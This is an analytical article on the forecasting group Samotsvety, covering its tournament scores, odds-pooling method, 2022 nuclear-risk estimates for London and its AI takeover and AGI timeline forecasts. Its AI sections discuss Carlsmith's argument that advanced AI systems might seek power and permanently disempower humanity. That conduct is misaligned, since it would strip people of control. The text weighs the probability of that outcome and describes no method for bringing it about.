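# Samotsvety's forecasts of AI timelines and AI catastrophe

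## The team, its record and its nuclear forecasts, 2020–2022

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small group that estimates the probabilities of future events, from Supreme Court rulings to nuclear war. Its best-known forecasts concern artificial intelligence. In September 2022 its members gave a 25% chance that by 2100 AI systems will have taken power from humanity in pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. In January 2023 they estimated the year by which there is a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist, and their answers averaged 2041. They defined AGI by a demanding version of the Turing test. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, took these numbers seriously because the group had won forecasting tournaments. The main dispute about the group's work is how far success on tournament questions, most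 of which settle within a year, supports forecasts about unprecedented events decades away.

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety, which shares its name with a Soviet pop band. They competed on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site, and met regularly to argue over the questions. A Georgetown University think tank had set up the site to inform US policymakers, and it later became INFER. New members joined because of their forecasting records on INFER and two other public sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, and partly through social connections. By September 2022 the team listed fifteen forecasters, including a philosopher, a former public health doctor and several students.

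### Scores and tournament results

These sites usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not, the squared gaps are 0.04 and 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.065. If the site's other forecasters gave 60% and 50%, their squared gaps are 0.16 and 0.25. The relative Brier score uses the forecaster's squared gaps minus theirs, here −0.12 and −0.16, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the others. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the main merit of the Brier score is that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting a probability they do not believe.

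Foretell's first season ran from February 2020 to March 2021. Samotsvety won the team competition with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up. The opposition was thin, since the runner-up had barely beaten the crowd. Samotsvety's three members also did excellently as individuals, finishing fifth, sixth and seventh on a leaderboard where Sempere (2021), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, counted 646 people.

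The team won again in 2021 against a stronger field that included about 50 paid professionals, but its margin is less clear. Samotsvety's current record page gives its 2021 score as −3.259, with −0.889 for the next team and −0.267 for the professionals. The September 2022 version gave −2.43, −1.039 and 0.064. The team does not explain the change. The totals probably kept moving as late-resolving questions from the 2021 season were scored, since INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) says that accuracy scores are cumulative and that team rankings update whenever a question is scored. The 2021 score of one member, Molly Hickman, also changed between the two versions, from −1.684 to −1.624. A larger roster may also account for part of the change in the team's score, because the newer page lists four individual placings for the team instead of three, and Hickman's fourth place seems to be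 the addition.

A forecaster's cumulative score depends on both accuracy and the number of questions answered, and zero marks the level of the crowd. A team with twice the relative score of another has built up twice the lead over the crowd, which does not mean it made half the errors. Good Judgment Open gives a clearer view of accuracy per question. The twelve members whose scores on that site Samotsvety lists had Brier scores between 18% and 37% below the median. These figures slightly overstate the members' accuracy relative to the crowd. Lifland (2022), in *Personal forecasting retrospective*, wrote that his own lead (0.23 against 0.301) was "a bit inflated" because he sometimes picked questions on which the crowd looked badly wrong.

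In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) showed that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open is not proper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs. They also showed that Metaculus tournaments with prizes for the top few places encourage people to distort their probabilities and withhold information. These flaws do not mean the team's record was luck, since the team placed first in two seasons running and its members did well on several sites with different rules. But the record consists mostly of questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within twelve months (the whole 2021 season lasted nine), so forecasters soon learn whether they were right. It also belongs mainly to three people, while the team's later forecasts drew on a wider and changing group.

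Samotsvety became more widely known through one blog post, Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), which repeated the team's description of itself as about twice as good as the next-best team. If tournaments exist to find out whom to trust, Alexander wrote, "the science has spoken, and the answer is 'these guys'". Samotsvety still quotes the passage on its front page. Alexander also called them some of the world's best superforecasters, but he used the term loosely. The company Good Judgment gives the title Superforecaster to people with top records on its questions, and of the five team members behind the forecast he was praising, only Juan Cambeiro held it at the time.

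### How the team pools its answers

That forecast, like nearly all of the team's published numbers, combined the answers of several people. A plain average of small probabilities depends mostly on the highest answer. If three forecasters answer 1%, 10% and 40%, their average is 17%, and it would hardly change if the most sceptical forecaster went from 1% to one in a million.

Samotsvety uses the geometric mean of odds instead. Each probability *p* becomes odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.0101, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.091, which converts back to a probability of 0.091/1.091, or about 8%. The sceptic's forecast now has a meaningful effect on the result, because a step from 1% to 10% counts as much as a step from 10% to 55%. Each multiplies the odds by eleven.

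A sceptic can have too much influence on the pooled forecast, because a single answer close to zero lowers it sharply. The team therefore drops the highest and lowest answers before pooling. The dropped answers still have some influence, as Samotsvety (2022) pointed out with a toy example. The numbers 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 pool to 10 after trimming. Without the 0.1, trimming would remove the 1 and the 1,000, leaving 10 and 100, which pool to 31.6.

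### London, March 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, some effective altruists were wondering whether to leave large cities. Between 6 and 10 March, five members of the team and three outside forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear explosion would kill a given Londoner in the next month. This was the first time the team had turned its method on a catastrophe without precedent. Samotsvety (2022) broke the question into four steps:

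- a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next month: 0.067%
- a nuclear weapon hits London, given an exchange: 18%
- a well-informed resident fails to get out beforehand: 25%
- someone still in London dies: 78%

Multiplying these gives about 0.000024, or 24 micromorts (a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death). A person with 50 years left to live would lose about ten hours of life in expectation. For most people, the lost work and trouble of moving out would outweigh that, so the team advised against it.

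The pooling rule greatly affected this answer. Pooling all eight forecasts gave 3.1 micromorts, because one forecaster had put the risk at 0.0001. Trimming raised the result eightfold, to 24. The highest individual forecast was 112.5, so eight people with good records, looking at the same crisis in the same week, differed by a factor of about a million. Trimming is a sensible precaution against an outlier like 0.0001, but the tournaments had not tested whether the trimmed estimate was more accurate here.

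The team based its low figure partly on history. In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodríguez had combined several estimates into a 0.38% yearly chance of a US–Russian nuclear exchange. The team thought this was too high for the period since the Cold War, given new methods of de-escalation and the lessons of past close calls. It also doubted that a crisis would escalate to the mass killing of civilians, since both sides would have a chance to stop at each step.

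### Scoblic's objections

On 26 March the nuclear expert J. Peter Scoblic replied at length. Scoblic, a fellow at the think tank New America, had worked on the approval of the New START arms treaty as a Senate committee official. In *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, Scoblic (2022) reluctantly gave his own estimate for every step so that both sides could see where they disagreed.

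| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–NATO nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| Informed resident does not get out | 25% | 70% |
| Death, given a hit | 78% | 78% |
| Total risk for a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

Scoblic's estimate of the chance of a nuclear exchange was close to Samotsvety's, though he reached it differently. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so there are no past cases to count. He therefore started from Russia and NATO's long history of avoiding direct combat, and estimated a 5% chance of a conventional war between them within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear. He also questioned the team's account of history, pointing out that its link for "new de-escalation methods" led to an article on the Moscow–Washington hotline, which dates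 from 1963, and that several of the arms control treaties that had kept the two sides predictable to each other had since collapsed.

Scoblic criticised the 18% most heavily. It implied that London would be spared 82% of the time after Russia and NATO had already used nuclear weapons against each other. He considered this a confident answer to an open question, since strategists have argued since the early Cold War over whether anyone could contain a nuclear war once it had begun, and they have almost no data. Russian doctrine lists administrative and political centres, such as London, as targets. John Hyten, then the head of US Strategic Command, had said in 2018 that his command's annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. Scoblic thought 50% was defensible and chose 65%. He put the chance of failing to escape the city at 70%, partly out of the same pessimism and partly because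 crowds might try to leave at once.

Yagudin and Sempere answered that most of the gap was an artefact. Their readers were unusual, and some had written down in advance what events would make them leave London, so 25% was fair for them. This alone accounted for a factor of about three. They also noted that Rodríguez had used a plain average. The geometric mean of odds lowers her 0.38% to 0.13%, and a lower starting estimate should lead to a lower final one. On the open question, they argued that ignorance need not mean 50%. Someone who knew nothing would give 25% to each of four possible outcomes (a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, escalation to cities like London), and both governments' fear of losing their capitals should push the last one lower.

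They also denied that a lack of past cases makes it impossible to put a probability on nuclear war. One can start with Laplace's law of succession, under which an event that has not happened in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. Sempere had done this in March. He counted 69 years from 1953, which he took as the start of the Russian arsenal, and got 1/71, or 1.4% a year. He halved this, reasoning that the rule tends to overestimate, and arrived at about 0.06% a month, very near the team's pooled figure.

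Scoblic accepted the correction to Rodríguez's average and said it would lower his estimate a bit. He agreed that people who left at the first warning signs would have a much better chance of escape than he had assumed, though he wondered how many would really stay away for months. He also agreed that a hard question does not always warrant even odds. But he did not accept the four outcomes. He argued that containment on one battlefield, in one region, in the whole of Ukraine and in neighboring countries could just as well be listed as separate possibilities, and that each addition would make a strike on London look less likely without any new evidence. He asked whether anyone had checked models of this sort against real forecasts of rare events. He still thought uncontrolled escalation was a strong possibility, because each side has reason to fire before it loses its weapons on the ground.

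Scoblic seems to have the stronger case in this last exchange, though his concession about leaving early lowers his estimate. Replacing his 70% with the team's 25% cuts his total from 370 to about 130 micromorts, close to the estimate of the team's most pessimistic member. The correction to Rodríguez matters less than Yagudin and Sempere supposed, because Scoblic did not use her figure to calculate his 370. The remaining gap is more than fivefold, and most of it comes from the chance that a nuclear war would reach London, which the team put at 18% and Scoblic at 65%. A good record at forecasting elections and technology helps little with that question, and a career in arms control doesn't settle it either. In the post that made the team famous, Alexander also discussed a review by Yagudin's firm, Arb, of studies comparing forecasters with experts. He was left with only a vague impression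 that forecasters are about as good as experts in some cases.

Forecasts were also misquoted. Samotsvety noted that a CNN opinion piece that June had turned its 0.8% yearly chance of any Russia–NATO nuclear exchange into a 0.8% chance of a nuclear attack on London. The team later misquoted Scoblic's 5% chance of a conventional war within a year as his chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, which made his estimate of the nuclear risk look about fifty times higher than it was.

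### The October 2022 update

By the autumn Ukraine was retaking territory and Russia was again threatening to use nuclear weapons. On 3 October the team published new forecasts from seven people. Lifland commented but gave no numbers, so the seven included only two of the three tournament winners. After correcting an aggregation error the next day, the team gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month and a 16% chance within a year. It put the risk of a strike on London at about 0.02% over one to three months, compared with 0.012% over one month in its March forecast, and advised readers to leave if Russia used a tactical weapon in Ukraine.

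This time the team published every answer, so anyone can check the calculation. The forecasts for the year were 0.5%, 11%, 11%, 11%, 20%, 38% and 42%. Dropping the lowest and highest and pooling the rest gives 16%. Pooling all seven gives 12%, and their plain average is 19%. The choice of method changes this figure by a few points, much less than it changed the March estimate of the risk to London.

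The forecasters openly expressed doubts about their estimates. One wrote that the "proven technique" of building on base rates applied less well here, and cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open that forecasts should not go below 5% when a decision rests with one person. The team also directly estimated the chance of a nuclear strike on London in October at 0.066%, three times the product of its estimates for the separate steps. It had expected the product to be larger, because the steps covered a longer period. Sempere thought the size of his revision since March suggested that his earlier forecast had not allowed enough for bad news. Other members replied that the earlier forecast had covered only March.

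On 19 October the team added that its estimates already seemed a bit out of date, and pointed to newer ones from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation with some of the same members. In UnHerd (2022) the Swift Centre's forecasters put the risk of nuclear use at around 1.6% in any 30-day period, less than a third of Samotsvety's figure for a month. If that risk stayed constant for a year, it would compound to about 18%, so the two groups disagreed more about the risk over the next month than about the risk over a year.

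Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine that month or in the following year. This does not show that the 16% forecast was a mistake, and it hardly helps in choosing between forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *Ukraine Post #8*, had warned in the spring that for nuclear war "all scoring rules and wagers are essentially useless", and he was nearly right about October. A forecast of 5.3% implied a 94.7% chance of a month without nuclear use, and a forecast of 1.6% implied 98.4%. The quiet month therefore favours the lower forecast by a factor of 1.04. It would take about 78 such months in a row, with the same two forecasts each time, to favour it by 20 to 1.

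## The AI risk forecasts of September 2022

Samotsvety's AI forecasts grew out of a disagreement about *What We Owe the Future* (2022), in which the philosopher William MacAskill put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. In such a takeover, AI systems seize power in pursuit of unintended aims. On 1 September, Lifland (2022) argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that 3% was much too low and gave a far higher figure. He wrote that he had expected "tons of skepticism" when Samotsvety discussed the subject, but almost every member gave at least a 5% chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%.

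Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, asked in the comments whether the team would publish its numbers. Lifland replied that the existing forecasts were poorly recorded, because some members had missed sessions, and covered only the period to 2070. Separately, the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, asked the team for three forecasts about AGI. Lifland surveyed the members again on all five questions and posted the results on 9 September. Eleven people answered, including all three winners of the Foretell tournaments.

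### Carlsmith's report

The team prepared mainly by studying a long report by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which members discussed section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most had read it, though Samotsvety noted that those short of time might only have skimmed it or watched a recorded talk. About five members had some expertise in AI. Lifland, for example, had done some undergraduate research on making models robust to attack, then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

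In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered what he called APS (advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness) systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could gain by having power over people.

His argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems, and there are strong incentives to do so. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. Some deployed systems then seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe,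 meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on either number. The result ranged from about 1% with low inputs to 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He doubted that his premises were precise enough for a prediction market. He also noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. Samotsvety's members came to the subject largely through his report and discussed it with each other, so their eleven answers are less independent than eleven answers about an election would be.

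### The five questions

The right-hand column gives the lowest and highest individual answers. The column to its left pools the answers of only the five members who were not highly engaged in effective altruism (EA) before joining the team.

| Question | All (11 people) | Not highly engaged in EA before joining (5 people) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
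| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Wildeford's request led to the questions on takeover and transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasters assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before APS systems arrived in the takeover question, or before TAI arrived in the TAI question.

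The remaining three questions came from the FTX Foundation, made no such assumption, and used an economic definition of AGI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) spelled out the definition two weeks later. Under it, AGI exists once AI systems have transformed the economy, or the world in some other way, as profoundly as they would if, for any job a human can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. The systems need not be able to do every job. AI that causes human extinction also counts as AGI, even though its effects might never appear in economic statistics.

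The team's 38% and 25% forecasts are for different events. The 38% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including deliberate misuse, and has no deadline, while the 25% covers only misaligned takeover by 2100. It therefore means little that multiplying the 38% by the team's 81% chance of TAI gives 31%, which is fairly close to 25%.

The 38% is also conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, and many people think early AGI would be more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare. In a *Forecasting thread* on the subject that same month, one contributor put the risk at 65% if AGI arrived before 2025 and at 45% if it arrived after 2060. Multiplying the 38% by the chance of AGI by 2100 applies the risk estimated for AGI before 2070 to AGI that arrives later.

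Even if the definitions and dates matched, multiplying Samotsvety's pooled probability of AGI by its pooled probability of catastrophe given AGI would not generally equal the pooled overall risk, because the team pooled each question separately. For example, if one forecaster gives 90% to AGI and 80% to catastrophe if it comes, and another gives 30% and 5%, their overall risks are 72% and 1.5%. The geometric mean of odds, the team's usual method, pools these to 17%. Pooling each question first and then multiplying gives 21%.

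The Future Fund, the part of the FTX Foundation that paid for work on humanity's long-term future, offered $500,000 for any new analysis that moved its estimates past set thresholds, and $1.5 million for the largest shifts. The estimates came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if AGI came by 2070, and the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. All three are lower than Samotsvety's, though the 15% leaves out catastrophes that the team's 38% includes. The upper threshold for the 15% was 35%, so adopting the team's number would have crossed it. FTX went bankrupt in November, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023 on two nearly identical questions.

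### The gap between 25% and 14%

Lifland published the separate figures for the five less engaged members to ease worries about in-group bias. Most of them had barely encountered effective altruism before joining. They gave a takeover a 14% chance, against 25% for the whole team, and their odds of catastrophe given AGI by 2070 were about half the team's. But they thought TAI and AGI by 2100 slightly more likely than the full team did. They therefore differed from the full team mainly on how dangerous such AI would be.

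Samotsvety did not publish a pooled figure for the other six members, who were already highly engaged. Given the pooled forecasts of 25% and 14%, and individual extremes of 3% and 91.5%, it must have been between about a quarter and a half. The headline figure would have changed noticeably if the team had recruited more people from one background and fewer from the other. Lifland stressed that the team applied no ideological test to new members, but acknowledged that recruiting through social connections had made the group "a bit more EA-skewed".

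The gap does not show which group was closer to the truth. People who already feared AI may have been drawn to effective altruism, where they met others who agreed with them. The more engaged members may also have read more of the arguments and found them convincing. The five were also an imperfect comparison group because they had taken part in the same team's discussions, and several had become more involved in effective altruism after joining.

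The 14% is also based on only three people's answers, because the highest and lowest of the five were trimmed. If one of those three had answered 25% instead of 10%, and that was still not the highest answer, the pooled figure would have been 19%. The 14% is good evidence that members with little history in the movement did not dismiss the risk, but it depends too much on individual answers to serve as a corrected version of the 25%.

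### The spread of answers

The answers to the takeover question ranged from 3% to 91.5%. In odds, the highest was about 350 times the lowest. Unlike in the London forecast, leaving out the highest and lowest answers hardly affected the result. The pooled forecast is 25% without them and 27% with them, because they are far out on opposite sides and nearly cancel.

So the 25% is a stable summary of these eleven answers, even though the forecasters disagreed widely. One put the chance of a takeover at 3% and another at 91.5%. They would recommend very different policies, and at least one of them badly misjudged the evidence available in 2022, although both belonged to a group chosen for good judgment. If skill at short-term questions carried over strongly to this one, the members' answers should have been closer together, particularly after weeks of discussing the same report.

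A reader commented on how wide the ranges were. Lifland replied that wide ranges are common on questions this complex, where people start from intuitions that argument rarely shifts, and that a narrow range would have made him suspect the members of copying one another. He added that on some questions there were one or two outliers at each end, while the other answers were fairly close. The team did not publish the individual answers, though it did so for its nuclear forecasts a few weeks later, so readers cannot tell whether most members were near 25% or whether that figure lies between two separate groups.

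The team published no reasons either, because members lacked the time to write them up. This omission matters more than it would for a tournament question, whose outcome eventually shows who was right. Nobody could examine the 25% step by step, as Scoblic had examined the London forecast in March, singling out the 18% as its weak point. Sempere, one of the eleven, set out his own doubts about the case for high AI risk a few months later, but in September readers had only Lifland's review.

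### Lifland's 35%

Lifland used Carlsmith's six premises but extended the date to 2100.

| Premise | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 75% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% |
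| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 35% |

Most of the sevenfold difference comes from the third and fifth premises, which together account for nearly a factor of four. They concern how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human power. The thirty extra years explain little of the difference.

Lifland thought it would be very hard to control an agent much more capable than oneself, and compared humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company. Existing alignment research did little to reassure him, and his main hope was that less dangerous AI systems could help with it. On the loss of power, he took up an argument by Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had reviewed Carlsmith's report, that an AI system would need a rather particular level of ability to do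 a trillion dollars of damage without being able to defeat humanity. Carlsmith thought there was a very big difference between doing that much damage and defeating humanity, and expected earlier and smaller failures to prompt recalls, regulation and international agreements. This is one of their main points of disagreement, and neither had a comparable past event to cite.

Lifland relied partly on a report by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, to estimate when powerful AI would arrive. The report gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2100 even on the conservative assumption that developing TAI would take as much computation as all the animals in evolutionary history performed. He treated 50% as a soft lower limit and settled on 80%, because AI was already speeding up AI research a little and most of the people he respected on the subject gave at least 67%.

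The review first gave 40%. Lifland had left out one of the 0.8s when multiplying, which produced 44%, and then lowered the result to 40%. A reader noticed the error five days later, when the post had more than 200 points and about 30 comments. Lifland corrected the figure to 35% and said the correction hardly changed the argument. He had already written that further thought might move his estimate anywhere from 10% to 90%.

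Another commenter, titotal, thought it suspicious that six probabilities about "wildly different questions" all fell between 75% and 95%. Lifland agreed that it was a little suspicious, but replied that Carlsmith had obtained the premises by splitting up a scenario he already took seriously, so they were not a random set of claims. A forecaster who avoids high probabilities will also get too low an answer when multiplying many steps. Carlsmith had worried about the same bias and tried the argument with only three premises. He again got about 5%, but admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

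Lifland explained in his reply why high numbers are permissible, but he gave no evidence for these particular ones and accepted that forecasts of this sort always involve some "quantifying vibes". His estimate is also a poor guide to what the other ten were thinking, since it is well above the team's pooled estimate and more than twice the figure for the five less engaged members.

### Metaculus, superforecasters and AI researchers

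The bluntest objection posted under the forecasts was that Metaculus's estimate was only 2–2.5%, and that a tenfold difference between two groups of forecasters needed explaining.

They had answered different questions. The Metaculus figure came from *Ragnarök series* (Besiroglu, 2019), a running summary of forecasts about global catastrophes, and combines several linked forecasts. Forecasters first estimate how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they estimate how likely AI is to be the cause, and in a further question in the series (2019), how likely an AI catastrophe is to cut the population by at least 95%. A takeover that left most people alive but powerless would not count towards the figure.

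But the difference in wording can't plausibly explain the whole gap. For 25% and 2.5% to be consistent, nine in ten takeovers would have to leave more than 5% of humanity alive or kill people too slowly to count. Lifland gave two other explanations. Metaculus rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of those who forecast on AI there had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. The site also pools forecasts from anyone who opens an account, while Samotsvety selects its members. Another commenter added that forecasters who were too optimistic won't lose points if the world ends.

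Metaculus users have also given much higher answers to a differently framed question. *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022), which opened a month later and asks about several possible arrival dates, lists forecasts of 28% if AGI arrives in the 2030s and about 15% if it arrives after 2040. Multiplying even the 15% by Samotsvety's 73% chance of AGI by 2100 gives 11%. Part of the apparent disagreement between the two groups therefore comes from the difference between Metaculus forecasts on the two questions. That difference is a reason to distrust the 2–2.5%, but it does little to support the 25%.

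Lifland also published a ranking of whose AI forecasts he would defer to. Individuals with good judgment who had spent a lot of time on the question, such as Cotra and Carlsmith, came first. Samotsvety came next, followed by pooled forecasts from superforecasters, and then AI experts with good judgment who had not thought much about forecasting the risk. He was least sure where to put the experts. By this ranking, Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070 deserved more weight than Samotsvety's 25%.

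Some readers questioned whether Samotsvety should be ranked above the superforecasters. Lifland pointed out that he, Sempere and Yagudin held three of the top four places on INFER, ahead of every superforecaster there. He also cited two of the superforecasters' forecasts that he had criticised in advance. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, they put the chance of an invasion at 16%, while he put it at 45%. In 2021 they gave a 14% chance that a weekly measure of US COVID cases would pass 140,000 a day, and it peaked at about 150,000.

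One commenter replied that anybody can find a few misses in a long record, and asked for a comparison on preregistered questions. Lifland agreed and said he would welcome a tournament. The invasion favours his forecast over theirs by a factor of about 2.8, which is modest evidence from a question he picked himself. A superforecaster in the same discussion thought that Samotsvety probably put more effort into each question, but had less diverse members and a cruder way of pooling forecasts than the larger platforms. A preregistered contest on ordinary questions would have shown only which group was better at that kind of question. A tournament that asked superforecasters about human extinction was already under way, and its results came out in 2023. The Future Fund, which planned to use superforecasters as judges for its prize, acknowledged that their advantage was proven only for "shorter-term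 events" and described them as a lay jury.

The members disagreed about surveys of AI researchers. Lifland gave them little weight, arguing that most researchers do not regard forecasting powerful AI as part of their job and that their answers were incoherent. In one well-known survey, researchers gave very different dates for human-level machine intelligence and for the full automation of labour. When a reader asked what would change his mind, Lifland said that his 80% probability of AGI by 2100 would fall to 70% if researchers gave fairly coherent answers averaging about 25%.

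Yagudin took the surveys more seriously. In a recent poll of researchers who work on language, only 17% had agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve every important problem in their field. Yagudin found this surprising and moved somewhat towards later AGI and lower risk. In the same poll, 36% thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war, but this result was harder to interpret.

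Incoherence is a fair criticism of the researchers' answers, but it was visible only because the survey asked them about nearly the same thing in two ways. Samotsvety's members answered a similar pair of questions only once, about TAI and AGI by 2100. The highest answer was 99.5% for TAI and 80% for AGI. A forecaster could reconcile these by expecting about a one-in-five chance that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would come first, or by reading the two definitions quite differently. Without the members' reasons, nobody outside the team can tell which explanation applies.

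## The AGI timeline update of January 2023

Samotsvety's next AI forecast dealt only with timing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, was reviewing published forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, and asked the team for new numbers. Members met on 21 January 2023 to discuss the question, and three days later three of them, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), posted the results in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. They listed eight anonymous forecasts and thanked ten people for submitting forecasts or joining the discussion. Eight of those ten had also forecast in September, but three of the September forecasters were not among them. The team warned that members who found AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part.

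### A Turing test read "in spirit"

In September the team had used the FTX Foundation's economic definition of AGI. In January it instead defined the arrival of AGI as the development of a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5% human" with access to experts on various topics. In a Turing test, judges question an AI and human participants and try to tell them apart. The test is adversarial if the judges seriously try to identify the AI and the humans seriously try to show that they are human. Samotsvety (2023) defined a top-5% human as someone who answers general and specific knowledge questions better than 95% of the population. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human participants.

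This pass mark is lower than it sounds. If there are three humans, a judge counts in the AI's favour by ranking it above any one of them. Judges guessing at random would do so three-quarters of the time, and the AI needs only half the judges. The questioning is what makes the test hard, since judges can ask about any subject and probe any known weakness of AI systems. The team did not say how long the questioning should last. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a minimum of two hours for a similar test, and by October 2025 forecasters there expected an AI to pass in May 2029.

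The team admitted that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and economically valuable. Sempere (2023) had made this argument on the day of the meeting in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, named after the test for spotting androids in the film *Blade Runner*. He suggested that the output of image models might remain recognizable by hidden watermarks, a certain kind of prettiness, or errors in hands and teeth. To avoid such edge cases, the team told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit".

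One commenter, aogara, thought the definition could fail in both directions. An AI might transform the economy or take over the world while judges could still identify it. Another might pass the test and change little, because regulation held it back or it cost more than human workers, and it might pose no serious danger if it had no goals of its own. aogara proposed forecasting other things:

- economic growth, or AI's share of the inputs to the economy, which anyone could check each year
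- the date at which humanity loses power, or the point after which it can no longer prevent this
- the first year in which world energy use exceeds 130% of every earlier year's

Matthew Barnett had written the energy question for Metaculus. It would register an AI takeover even if the human economy collapsed, since the AI would presumably still use energy.

Yagudin replied that the instruction to read the definition in spirit dealt with the edge cases. Sempere objected to the economic measure, arguing that GDP misses much of the value people create. Wikipedia, for example, adds little to GDP. A week later aogara accepted Yagudin's answer in part, but still thought that people treat AGI too much as one thing and suggested separate forecasts for language, robotics and vision.

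Yagudin's answer works for the forecasters, who could agree roughly on what they meant, but less well for anyone who later wants to score their forecasts. If an AI does most office work but a trained judge can still tell within ten minutes that it is an AI, someone will have to decide whether AGI has arrived, and the team named no one to do so. The tournament questions behind the team's track record had written rules and someone to apply them.

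### The eight forecasts

The team asked each forecaster for the probability of AGI by three dates, and for the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. No forecaster is labelled F2 in the published results.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | none |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
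| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | none |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

People usually quote the year 2041 from this update. Six of the eight forecasters gave years between 2034 and 2039, with a mean of 2037, and the two more sceptical members gave 2050 and 2060, so 2041 falls in the gap between the two groups. The median of all eight forecasts is 2038.

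The mean year for a 90% chance of AGI, 2164, is less reliable because it rests on only six of the eight answers. F1 and F6 gave no year because they thought the chance that AGI would ever arrive was only 80–90%. Otherwise, they expected some other catastrophe to come first. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median of all eight answers lies between 2200 and 2250.

Samotsvety also published intervals around each mean, which describe how far the forecasters differed from one another. The team calculated them by adding and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, assuming that the forecasters' answers follow a bell curve. The 80% interval for the 50% year runs from 2030 to 2053, but the team's own figures imply about a one-in-three chance, not an 80% chance, that AGI will arrive between those years. For the 90% year, the method produced a 95% interval from 2008 to 2320, which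 starts 15 years before the forecast was made. Each forecaster's own uncertainty was much wider than the disagreement over the 50% year. F7, for instance, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 10% chance that it would not exist by 2250.

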